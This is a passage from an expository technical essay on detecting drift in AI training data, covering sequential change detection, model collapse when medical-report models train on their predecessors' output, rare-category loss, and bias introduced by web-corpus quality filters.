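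The rule also assumes that the monitor uses all the evidence in each reading. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the rule to language models that start making things up partway through an answer. It gave a delay of about 1.3 tokens, with one false alarm per hundred tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Itkin attributed much of the gap to the detectors' per-token score, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence.

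### How long a slow change takes to detect

The first batches after a slow drift begins provide very little evidence of it. Suppose the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations per batch, and each batch supplies one reading. Evidence grows with the square of the shift, so the first batch provides $0.01^2/2$, or 0.00005 nats, and the tenth provides a hundred times as much.

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended the delay rule to changes that grow over time. The alarm comes roughly when the total evidence reaches $\ln \gamma$. For an average of 1,000 batches between false alarms, that is 6.91 nats:

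$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(0.01\,i)^2}{2} = 0.00005 \times \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6} \ge 6.91$$

The evidence totals 6.89 after 74 batches and 7.17 after 75. An ideal detector, given the rate of drift but not its starting point, therefore needs about 75 batches, and by then the mean has moved by 0.75 standard deviations. More than a third of the evidence comes from the last ten batches. As with sudden changes, the estimated number of batches is probably too high.

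A Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate that flagged only rises would take about 100 batches on average to detect the drift, and by then the shift would have reached a full standard deviation.

For a drift of $s$ standard deviations per batch, the sum is close to $s^2n^3/6$, which gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{6\ln\gamma}{s^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Halving the speed of the drift makes detection take about 1.6 times as long, but the shift is about 20% smaller when it is detected. Very slow drift is therefore no harder to catch before it grows large, as long as the monitor keeps comparing new batches with the same starting point.

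### Comparing each batch with the one before

Comparing each batch with the previous one needs no archive, but it makes slow drift hard to detect. Under the same drift, the expected difference between neighboring batches is always 0.01. That difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, larger than that of a single reading, so the drift shifts it by only 0.007 standard deviations.

Suppose this monitor gives a false alarm in one comparison out of 1,000. The drift increases the chance of an alarm in each comparison from 0.1% to about 0.102%. Over 75 batches, the chance of at least one alarm is about 7.4% with the drift and 7.2% without it. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after 1,000 batches the mean has moved by ten standard deviations but the expected difference in the latest comparison is still 0.01 standard deviations.

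Using the average of the last ten batches as the reference is only slightly better. This average lags the current batch by five and a half batches, so the expected difference stays at 0.055 standard deviations however long the drift continues.

The developer can still recover the evidence of drift by adding up the differences between neighboring batches. The middle readings cancel out, leaving the latest reading minus the first, which is a comparison with a fixed reference.

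### From patients to training examples

For a training corpus, a reading can be any number that summarizes a batch, such as the average length of its documents, the share from one website, or the share of answers that end with a joke. If the trait's normal rate is $p_0$ and a random sample of $n$ examples from batch $t$ shows a rate of $\hat p_t$, the reading is

$$x_t = \frac{\hat p_t - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

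In the earlier example of slow drift, jokes rose from 2% of answers by 0.1 percentage points per batch, and detecting the first step alone required 123,000 examples. With only 1,000 examples from each batch, a step is 0.23 standard deviations, and by the ramp calculation an ideal detector with a fixed reference needs nine batches. That is 9,000 examples in total, and by then the rate will have reached 2.9%.

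Real batches vary more than random sampling would explain, because their prompts and sources differ. The developer should therefore estimate the standard deviation from past batches instead of using the formula. If the estimate is twice the formula's value, detection takes 15 batches and the rate reaches 3.5%. Charting each source separately reduces this extra variation, as leaving out the kidney patients did for creatinine.

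A laboratory wants to detect changes in the analyzer, and changes in the patients make that harder. With a training corpus, the developer wants to detect changes in the examples, so the word counter or classifier that measures them has to stay the same. If the developer replaces the model that judges whether an answer is deferential, the chart may jump although the data have not changed. As a equivalent of the laboratory's control sample, the developer can keep a few thousand old examples and score them again with every batch. Any change in their scores must come from the judge.

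*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends the same kind of monitoring for language models in use. It recommends choosing a score, estimating its normal behavior, applying an alarm rule, and responding to alarms with an audit or human review. These steps suit a score chosen in advance, but a monitor that learns what to watch needs different methods.

As with the search for overused words, watching many traits at once requires only moderately more data. A thousand charts, each with an average run length of 465 batches, would produce about two false alarms per batch. Reducing that to one false alarm every 465 batches requires an average run length of 465,000 batches for each chart. By the delay rule, detection then takes roughly twice as long.

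Laboratories have also agreed on how much drift matters. For example, a Chinese health standard allows a total error of 12% in a creatinine test. Nobody has set a comparable limit for jokes or goblins in training data, so a developer has to choose one before an alarm goes off, when it is less tempting to explain the change away.

### When to renew the reference

A baseline has to be large enough to be reliable. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulates a baseline of 100 readings from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and gets estimates of 49.5 and 4.5. Limits based on the estimated standard deviation are 10% too narrow, which causes extra false alarms. To be 90% sure of the intended run length, the chapter widens the EWMA limits from 2.938 to 3.384 standard deviations, though a larger baseline would need less widening.

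Developers change their data on purpose, so any reference eventually needs replacing. Xie notes that a fixed baseline may not suit a system that learns, and that after a real change the old guarantees may have to be rebuilt. But renewing the reference on a schedule keeps the monitor from detecting slow drift. If the data drift by 0.01 standard deviations per batch and the developer renews the reference every 20 batches, only 0.14 nats of evidence accumulate before each renewal, while an alarm requires 6.91. Each renewal then includes the drift so far in the new reference.

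It is safer to renew the reference only after a deliberate change to the data, or after someone has investigated an alarm and accepted the new level. The developer should first measure the difference between the old and new references, and also keep a chart against the original. Otherwise, small, well-justified changes can add up to a large one that nobody has approved.

Laboratory staff can easily explain away a real error. When results shift, they often blame the artificial control material, although the cause may be a new calibration or a reformulated reagent. They may then adjust the control chart to fit the new results, which makes the error look normal. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* describes shifts that routine quality control had missed in a test for the antibiotic. Doctors who reviewed a year of patients had found no harm by the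 time of the report.

### Accepting or rejecting whole batches

Factories that buy parts in bulk often use acceptance sampling. An inspector takes a random sample of $n$ items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if at most $c$ of them are faulty. If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, and the batch is much larger than the sample, the probability of acceptance is

$$P_a = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

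*Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, from the same textbook, gives a plan for batches of 1,000 in which the inspector checks 134 items and allows up to three faulty ones. The plan accepts 97% of batches with 1% faulty items, about 72% of those with 2%, and only 8% of those with 5%.

The plan limits how often bad batches get through, but it doesn't guarantee that an accepted batch is free of faults. Inspectors can get a stronger guarantee by checking every item in the rejected batches and replacing all the faulty ones they find. If they sample 50 items from each batch of 2,000 and allow up to two faulty items per sample, then in the long run an average of at most about 2.7% of items will be faulty after inspection, however bad the incoming batches are.

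These guarantees apply to items that an inspector can recognize as faulty, but data can drift without containing any faulty items. A developer can still use the method by counting a trait instead of a fault. To protect a rare kind of example, the rule has to set a minimum. In the earlier customer-service data, refusals fell from 2% of replies to 0.5%. If the developer checked 134 replies from each batch and rejected any batch whose sample contained no refusals, the rule would reject 51% of batches with the 0.5% rate, but also 7% of batches with the original 2% rate.

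The rule treats each batch separately, so a sample with one refusal counts for no more than a sample with five. A CUSUM can use the same counts and accumulate the near misses across batches. After a sudden fall to 0.5%, the rejection rule would take about two batches on average to react, but it would also reject about one good batch in fifteen. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, set to detect only falls, would take about eight batches to react, but according to the standard table it would average roughly 900 batches between false alarms.

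## Medical reports retrained on AI output: how rare findings disappear

Hospitals now use language models to draft X-ray reports, discharge summaries and clinic notes. The drafts stay in the medical records that developers use for training, so one model's errors can change the next model's training data. If the drafts mention rare findings slightly less often than doctors would, the next model learns from records in which those findings are rarer. A drifting laboratory analyzer, by contrast, doesn't change the patients, so staff can check it with fresh blood samples.

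Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

Late collapse is easy to notice. Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Early collapse is much harder to notice, because the common examples that remain may all be good.

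### How repeated sampling removes rare kinds

Even a perfect model can lose rare kinds. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, and each generation trains on 10,000 examples drawn from the previous model. A kind of example with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 will appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

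If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it without fresh data.

A kind that survives the first round can still disappear later. The number of copies that each copy leaves in the next round follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Let $q_t$ be the probability that a single copy's descendants die out within $t$ rounds. Then $q_0 = 0$ and $q_{t+1} = e^{q_t - 1}$. A kind that starts with ten expected copies disappears within $t$ rounds only if all ten lines die out, which has probability $q_t^{10}$.

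| Original frequency | Expected copies in 10,000 | Lost after 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 69% | 84% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 15% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 2.4% | 18% |

The average frequency of rare findings doesn't change, because those that survive become more common and offset those that vanish. If a corpus contains 500 rare diseases, their combined share may stay about the same while the number of diseases falls. A chart that groups all rare diseases into one category would not show this loss.

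The risk that a kind disappears depends on its expected number of copies, so a larger sample protects rarer kinds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many fears of collapse are exaggerated. They calculate that the expected number of rounds until only one kind remains grows in proportion to the number of examples drawn per round. With as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of such total collapse. But rare kinds disappear much sooner. With 10,000 examples per round, total collapse would take thousands of rounds, while a kind with one expected copy has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

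Real models can lose rare findings faster than a perfect model would, because developers often generate text with settings that favor likely words. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes two such settings. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely, and a top-p limit discards the least likely words.

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power $1/0.7$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which reduces the alternative to about 4%. A top-p limit of 0.95 then keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a combined probability of 95%. The first word has 96%, so the model never uses the alternative, although it would have been right one time in ten. Drawing more examples doesn't help, because every draw uses the same settings.

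### Four generations of medical text

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when medical models train on their predecessors' output. They trained a model on real data and had it write a synthetic dataset. They then trained a fresh copy of the original base model only on that dataset and had it write the next one. They repeated this until four generations had trained without real reports. Because no model inherited its predecessor's weights, any decline came through the data.

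The largest experiment used 216,307 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital and GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary of the generated reports had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample that He and colleagues examined, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained. The missing findings may still have occurred rarely outside the sample. By the rule of three, finding no fractures in 1,000 reports would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

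He and colleagues generated these reports with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, the same settings as in the example above. They didn't repeat the experiment with unrestricted sampling, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from those settings. I expect a large part did.

In another experiment, He et al. trained a model on 9,781 chest X-rays and their reports. They trained each later generation on the same real X-rays, but with reports generated by the previous model. The share of distinct reports in the output fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, or about 88 distinct reports for 9,781 patients. The vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94.

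The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports with no acute findings for X-rays that showed a critical problem, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so a check for invented findings would not have detected the increase in omissions.

He and colleagues also asked two physicians to correct 100 discharge summaries without knowing which generation of model had written each one. The physicians changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next generation, and an average of 87.6% from the two generations after that. The starting model was already poor, since the physicians changed more than half of its text, so the experiment may exaggerate how quickly a good model would decline.

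No doctor corrected the data between generations, whereas hospitals normally expect someone to check a draft report before signing it. A radiologist who compares the draft with the X-ray can add a fracture the draft left out, but a data reviewer who sees only a fluent report of a normal chest has no reason to reject it.

He and colleagues report some percentages that don't match their own figures. For example, they describe a fall in a safety score from 0.843 to 0.381 as 70% in one place and 55% in another. The correct figure is 55%. The counts are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

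### Scores that improve as the content shrinks

A common measure of variety in text is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. He and colleagues measured it in 790 hospital notes from several specialties and in the synthetic notes that followed. The total word counts below come from dividing the number of different words by the ratio.

| Notes | Type-token ratio | Different words | Total words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
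|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.0424 | 18,970 | 447,000 | 656 | 17 |
| Synthetic 1 | 0.0701 | 18,258 | 260,000 | 464 | 81 |
| Synthetic 2 | 0.0401 | 10,988 | 274,000 | 379 | 214 |
| Synthetic 3 | 0.0261 | 7,494 | 287,000 | 303 | 440 |
| Synthetic 4 | 0.0203 | 5,850 | 288,000 | 222 | 787 |

In the first synthetic generation, the ratio of different words to total words rose by about two-thirds, although the number of different words fell. The ratio rose because the synthetic notes contained much less text, and words repeat less often in shorter collections. Anyone comparing this ratio between batches should therefore use the same number of words from each.

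The smaller amount of text may also explain part of the fall from 656 medical terms to 464. It can't explain the later fall to 222, because the total amount of text grew slightly over those generations.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is about as uncertain as if choosing between 17 equally likely words at each step. Perplexity on real notes rose 45-fold, but it could be very low on the models' own output. In a related experiment with X-ray reports, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own text and 211.5 on real reports. A developer who tests each model on data like its latest training set would see nearly perfect predictions.

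Vocabulary can also grow while clinical content disappears. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, on records of glaucoma patients from a Beijing hospital. The vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words over the generations. Much of the growth came from irrelevant words, while names of glaucoma types, drugs and operations became rarer.

He and colleagues used a mild penalty for repeating words, which may also have contributed because it encourages a model to find new words whether or not they belong. Shumailov and colleagues had tried a much stronger penalty in their own experiment, and perplexity doubled.

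Even counting how often reports mention a disease can mislead. In the X-ray experiment, He and colleagues report that detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, fell from 82% to 30%. They also report that the share of X-rays in which the model identified pneumothorax rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, which they interpret as hallucination. But 95.2% is also the final share of reports that called the X-ray normal. Normal reports often include the phrase "no pneumothorax", so the second count may include reports that ruled it out.

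### A category that keeps its size but changes its contents

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, November 2026) shows how a broad category can hide a loss. The study used small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset. T-shirts made up 80% of the original mixture and bags 20%. Each model trained on 128 pictures, 72 of them fresh real ones and 56 generated by the previous model.

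They also altered the synthetic pictures before each round of training. The generator represents each picture as eight numbers, and they added random noise to those numbers before turning them back into a picture.

After six rounds, a classifier still identified more than 20% of the generated pictures as bags. Zhang and colleagues also counted the most typical bags, those the classifier scored at least as highly as the median real bag. Their share had fallen to 57.4% of its original level, compared with 81.9% without the added noise.

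The noise made some T-shirts look enough like bags to be counted as bags, and it made typical bags less typical. These effects partly canceled out in the overall count. In each round, the noise added an average of 2.3 percentage points to the share of bags among the synthetic pictures but removed 3.7 points from the share of typical bags.

Counting all bags together would not have revealed this loss at any sample size, because their share of the pictures hadn't fallen. Counting typical bags separately would have made it easy to find. Their share fell from about 10% of all pictures to about 5.7%, and by the sample-size formula used earlier, about 260 pictures are enough to detect that fall. The equivalent for X-ray reports would be to count fractures by location and type, as well as counting reports that mention any fracture.

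This was a small experiment with artificial noise and only one pair of categories, so we can't infer much from the 57% figure about how fast other models would decline. But it is good evidence that the loss can occur even when more than half of each training set is real. The lost examples were the most typical-looking bags, not oddities at the edge of the category.

### Measuring the tail directly

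The simplest method is to list the rare findings that matter and count them in the real and synthetic data. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) finds the categories that appear in the real data but never in the synthetic data, then adds up their shares of the real data. If masses and fractures are the main findings in 3% and 2% of real reports but never appear in the synthetic ones, the missing share is 5%.

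This measure changes only when a category has no examples left, which is late. *Blind-Spot Mass (2026)* instead proposes counting a category as poorly covered when it has fewer examples than a threshold, such as 50. Charting each important count against the reference set is even better for monitoring drift, because a fall from 200 fractures to 100 is already a warning. A list of categories will still miss any disease that nobody thought to include.

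Generative recall can be computed without a list. A neural network first turns each example into a point, placing similar examples close together. The usual method draws a sphere around each synthetic point, just large enough to reach, say, its fifth-nearest synthetic neighbor. Recall is the fraction of real points inside at least one sphere. Coverage, the measure used earlier for image generators, draws the spheres around real points instead and counts how many contain a synthetic point.

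Neither measure changes much when rare findings disappear if it is computed on the whole dataset. If fractures appear in 0.1% of real reports and vanish completely from the AI-generated ones, recall falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The developer should therefore compute recall separately for real reports of fractures, which means again having to decide which kinds of report matter.

Recall and coverage also have more basic problems. In another paper titled *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six measures of diversity on simple artificial data where the right answer was known. All six failed many of the tests. In one, the real data formed two clusters and the synthetic data formed a single wide cluster over both, and no measure gave the correct result. All six also failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical,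 which resembles an X-ray report where one missing word is the only sign of a missed tumor.

Another test is closer to gradual drift. Räisä and colleagues started with ten clusters and removed nine from the synthetic data, either one at a time or by shrinking all nine together. The usual recall measure responded properly when clusters vanished one by one but not when they shrank together, probably because a few remaining examples are enough to cover a cluster. Another measure, coverage, passed both versions but failed other tests.

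Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can establish whether a synthetic dataset is good in absolute terms, but they accept that a flawed measure can still be useful for comparisons. The scores change with dataset size, in many cases even at around 10,000 examples. A developer who charts recall over time should therefore keep the sample sizes and the neural network fixed.

Good–Turing estimation can show how much a sample has missed without naming any of the missing kinds. According to *Besting Good–Turing (2025)*, the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. The estimated share of kinds not yet seen is

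$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the sample and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 300 diagnoses appear only once in 10,000 reports, there is about a 3% chance that the next report will contain a new diagnosis.

The formula works because a kind with frequency $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

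$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the frequency of a kind multiplied by the chance that $n-1$ draws all miss it. The sum is therefore the expected total frequency of the kinds missing from a sample of $n-1$ examples, which is nearly the same as for a sample of $n$.

The estimate is fairly accurate in practice. *Forking (2026)* tested it on how often short phrases in new text continue with a word that never followed them in the training text. The estimates were 6% to 14% too low, but they correctly tracked how the rate changed with the phrase's frequency. The estimate also depends on how finely the kinds are divided. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models (2026)* notes that treating paraphrases as different kinds inflates it.

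When a model is collapsing, a falling Good–Turing estimate is a bad sign. The estimate measures how much a sample has missed from its own source, and a model that can write only 88 distinct reports will soon have produced all of them. If each distinct X-ray report counts as a kind, the figures from He and colleagues imply that the estimate fell from at least 92% to at most 0.9%. Someone who read it as a measure of missing content would think the synthetic data had become nearly complete. A model that invents irrelevant words, like the one trained on glaucoma records, could also raise an estimate based on words.

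A developer can apply the estimate to real and synthetic samples of equal size and investigate any large difference in either direction. Applying it to the real data alone also gives an idea of how much a list of named kinds is likely to leave out.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

In their main experiments, He and colleagues replaced all the real reports with synthetic ones. Collapse is much less severe when synthetic data are added to the real data instead. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements by training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The models' errors on test stories grew with every generation when each new set of stories replaced the last, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

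The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models on equally large collections of only the latest synthetic stories, and the errors still grew, though more slowly.

They proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy data. If $c$ is the expected error of the first model, the error of the $n$th is

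$$E_{\text{replace}} = cn, \qquad E_{\text{add}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}c \approx 1.64c$$

When data accumulate, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the pool, so its new noise adds $1/i^2$ of the first model's squared error. By the tenth model, the squared error is 1.55 times the first model's, compared with ten times when each batch replaces the previous one.

These results concern average error, which can stay low while rare cases disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw signs of this in an experiment with photographs of faces. Accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories.

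To see how accumulation affects a rare finding, suppose a model reproduces the finding at half its rate in the training data and every batch is the same size. The table gives the finding's share of the training data as a percentage of its original share.

| Rounds of synthetic data | Replace everything | Add to all earlier data | Replace, but with 25% real data each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
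| 4 | 6% | 49% | 41% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 35% | 40% |

With accumulation, the share keeps falling slowly and reaches about 11% after 99 rounds. With a fixed fraction of real data, it settles at a level above zero. If $g$ is the fraction of real data and $r$ is the rate at which the model reproduces the finding, that level is

$$\frac{g}{1-(1-g)r}$$

which is 40% when $g$ is 0.25 and $r$ is 0.5. In either case the original examples still exist, so a developer who notices the decline can reverse it by using more of them.

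Accumulation doesn't prevent every kind of harm. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies models that first choose which variables to use in a prediction, such as which of 4,088 genes. If earlier models have labeled the data badly enough, an irrelevant gene can appear more useful than a relevant one. Collecting more data with the same bias then only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

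Which arrangement is realistic depends on the corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is a poor model of training on the web, because old pages remain when synthetic pages are added. They suggest that it is more realistic to let the data accumulate and train on a sample of the pool. In experiments with this version, average error seems to level off, but nobody has proved that it must. If the sample size is fixed, each new model's sample also contains fewer of the original rare examples as the pool grows.

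That argument is convincing for web text, but replacement describes some narrower uses better. A developer might rewrite a fine-tuning set with each new model and discard the old version. A hospital might retrain a reporting tool on only the last two years of records, in which the share of AI-drafted reports keeps rising. According to a figure cited by He and colleagues, 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI by 2024. They acknowledge that contamination in practice may be more gradual than in their experiments.

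The two sides disagree less about the tail than about collapse as a whole. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and consider the catastrophic versions unlikely. They still expect some of the tail of the real data to disappear, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. *Position (2026)*, a third paper of that name, argues that speakers of less common languages and dialects will suffer first, because their text is already in the tail.

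Mixing in real data helped in the experiments by He and colleagues, though not equally for everything. They trained each generation of GPT-2 on 5,000 X-ray reports, some of them drawn from the original real reports. Perplexity on real reports started at about 5.4. After four generations, it was 211.5 with no real data, 8.2 with 25%, 6.8 with 50% and 6.2 with 75%, so the first 25% brought most of the benefit. Shumailov and colleagues had also found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data.

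But the models still wrote with an extremely small vocabulary. The fourth generation used only 43 different words with 25% real data, compared with 62 with none. The difference may be chance, but both numbers are far below the starting vocabulary of several thousand. The models had become much better at predicting real reports without writing more varied ones. Restrictive sampling settings could explain this, since they limit what a model writes even if it has learned the rarer words.

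Using more synthetic data didn't solve the problem either. He and colleagues increased the number of synthetic reports to 25,000 by the fourth generation, and the vocabulary was still only 84 words. Perplexity was higher, at 346.6, but results without real data varied too much to conclude that the extra reports did harm.

In a separate experiment with generated X-ray images, the share of male patients rose from 53.2% to 69.5% when the training data included no real data, and ended at 52.6% when half of it was real. The age distribution was harder to preserve. The average distance between the real and generated ages was 10.3 years with no real data, 10.5 with 25%, and still 7.6 with 75%. A developer who checked only the sex ratio would have concluded that half real data was enough.

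## Filters and AI judges: how selection changes a corpus

Rare kinds of text can also disappear from a corpus in which every document is real. Developers who train on web pages first filter out many of them, and if the filter rejects one kind of text more often than others, that kind becomes rarer in what remains.

### A list of forbidden words

C4 is a corpus of English web pages that developers have used to train several language models. Its makers started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One of their filters dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

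Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with and without the blocklist. They used a classifier trained on tweets to sort pages by dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

They also sorted a random sample of 100,000 rejected pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

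The dialect figures are less certain than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier on C4 and asked three native speakers of the dialect to read some of the pages it had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of those pages, and many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. The 42% therefore applies to a category that also includes a good deal of other text.

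### From removal rates to shares

A group's removal rate is the percentage of its documents entering a filter that the filter rejects. The removal-rate ratio is one group's rate divided by another's. In C4, the removal rate was 42% for African American English and 6.2% for White-aligned English, a ratio of about 6.8.

How much a filter changes a group's share of the corpus depends on how much of that group it keeps compared with the rest. Suppose it keeps 90% of common text and 60% of a rare kind that starts at 1% of the corpus. Out of 100,000 documents, it keeps 600 of the 1,000 rare ones and 89,100 of the 99,000 common ones. The rare kind now makes up 600 of 89,700 documents, or 0.67%, so its share has fallen by about a third.

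If $s_0$ is the original share, $s_n$ the share after $n$ passes, and $k$ the fraction of each kind that a pass keeps, then

$$\frac{s_n}{1-s_n} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{k_{\text{rare}}}{k_{\text{common}}}\right)^n$$

| Passes | Rare documents left, of 1,000 | Rare kind's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 600 | 0.67% |
| 2 | 360 | 0.45% |
| 3 | 216 | 0.30% |
| 5 | 78 | 0.13% |

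The C4 blocklist had almost the same effect as one pass in this example. According to counts from Deas and colleagues, it reduced the number of pages labeled as African American English from 447,032 to 280,604. It kept 63% of these pages, compared with 92% of all pages, so their share of the corpus fell by about a third, from 0.113% to 0.077%.

The removal-rate ratio can be misleading without the keep rates. A filter that removes 1% of common text and 4% of a rare kind has a ratio of 4, the same as in the example above, but it reduces the rare kind's share by only 3%. A strict filter that removes 92% of common text and 98% of a rare kind has a ratio of only 1.07, but it keeps 8% of the common text and 2% of the rare kind, which cuts the rare kind's share by about three-quarters.

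Running the same filter again at the same threshold removes nothing, because every remaining document has already passed. Losses build up when developers raise the threshold or apply a different filter. *IMU-1* (2026) describes applying a second quality filter to web text that had already passed one, first with a cutoff of 2.75 out of 5 and later with 3.2. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the top 50% of documents by educational score in one phase and the top 35% in the next. If two filters reject documents for similar reasons, the second will remove fewer than the table suggests, because the first will already have removed many of the same documents.

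Reading the documents that remain can't reveal whether a filter reduced the share of a rare kind of document. If that kind makes up 0.67% of the filtered corpus, it may have started at 1% and lost a third of its share, or started at 0.67% and passed through a filter that treated everything alike. The filtered corpus could be identical in both cases. Comparing it with a trusted reference set might show that the share is low, but not whether the filter or the original web pages caused this.

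### What a quality score measures

A common way to build a quality classifier is to train it to distinguish trusted texts from ordinary web pages. Developers then keep the pages that look most like the trusted texts.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt an early example, the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, which used Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as its trusted texts. The rebuilt filter was used to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher.

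Subject matter made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, so a high score did not indicate accuracy.

These results are less surprising given what such a classifier calculates. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary texts would give document $x$ the score

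$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where each $p$ is how common such a document is in that collection. Suppose personal diaries make up 2% of web pages but 0.2% of the trusted texts. If the classifier can recognize only the genre, every diary scores 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, however well written it is.

Other current filters are trained on an AI model's ratings. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the filter for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus of educational web pages, was trained on 450,000 ratings from 0 to 5 by Meta's Llama 3 model. A cutoff of 3 removed about 92% of the original data.

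Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web documents in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across that filter and two similar ones, rewriting moved 5% to 7% of documents from a score of 2 or less past the cutoff of 3. Rewriting can also make a text clearer, so some of the higher scores may have been deserved.

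The AI's ratings were part of the problem. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the AI, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the AI's. Most of these documents were probably unusual, though, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked ones whose scores changed most after rewriting.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 current filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language, their name for the dialect, than to White Mainstream English. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as a trusted source, so a formal reference collection doesn't always make a filter score the dialect lower. Most filters also scored transcripts of conversations higher than tweets or song lyrics in the same dialect.

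The dialect made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset kept by an educational filter. If the two counts are comparable, the filter kept documents in the dialect at about a thirtieth of the average rate. Some of that gap is intended, since the filter is meant to remove non-educational pages such as song lyrics. But the figures don't show how many useful explanations in the dialect it also removed.

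### Sampling what the filter rejected

To measure removal rates, a developer needs to keep some of what its filters reject. It needs only to log each rejected document's source, its score, and the filter and version that rejected it, and to save the full text of a random sample. The sample should include a fixed number of documents from each filter, or nearly all of it will come from the strictest one. It also has to cover the whole range of scores, because documents that barely failed may be very different from the rest.

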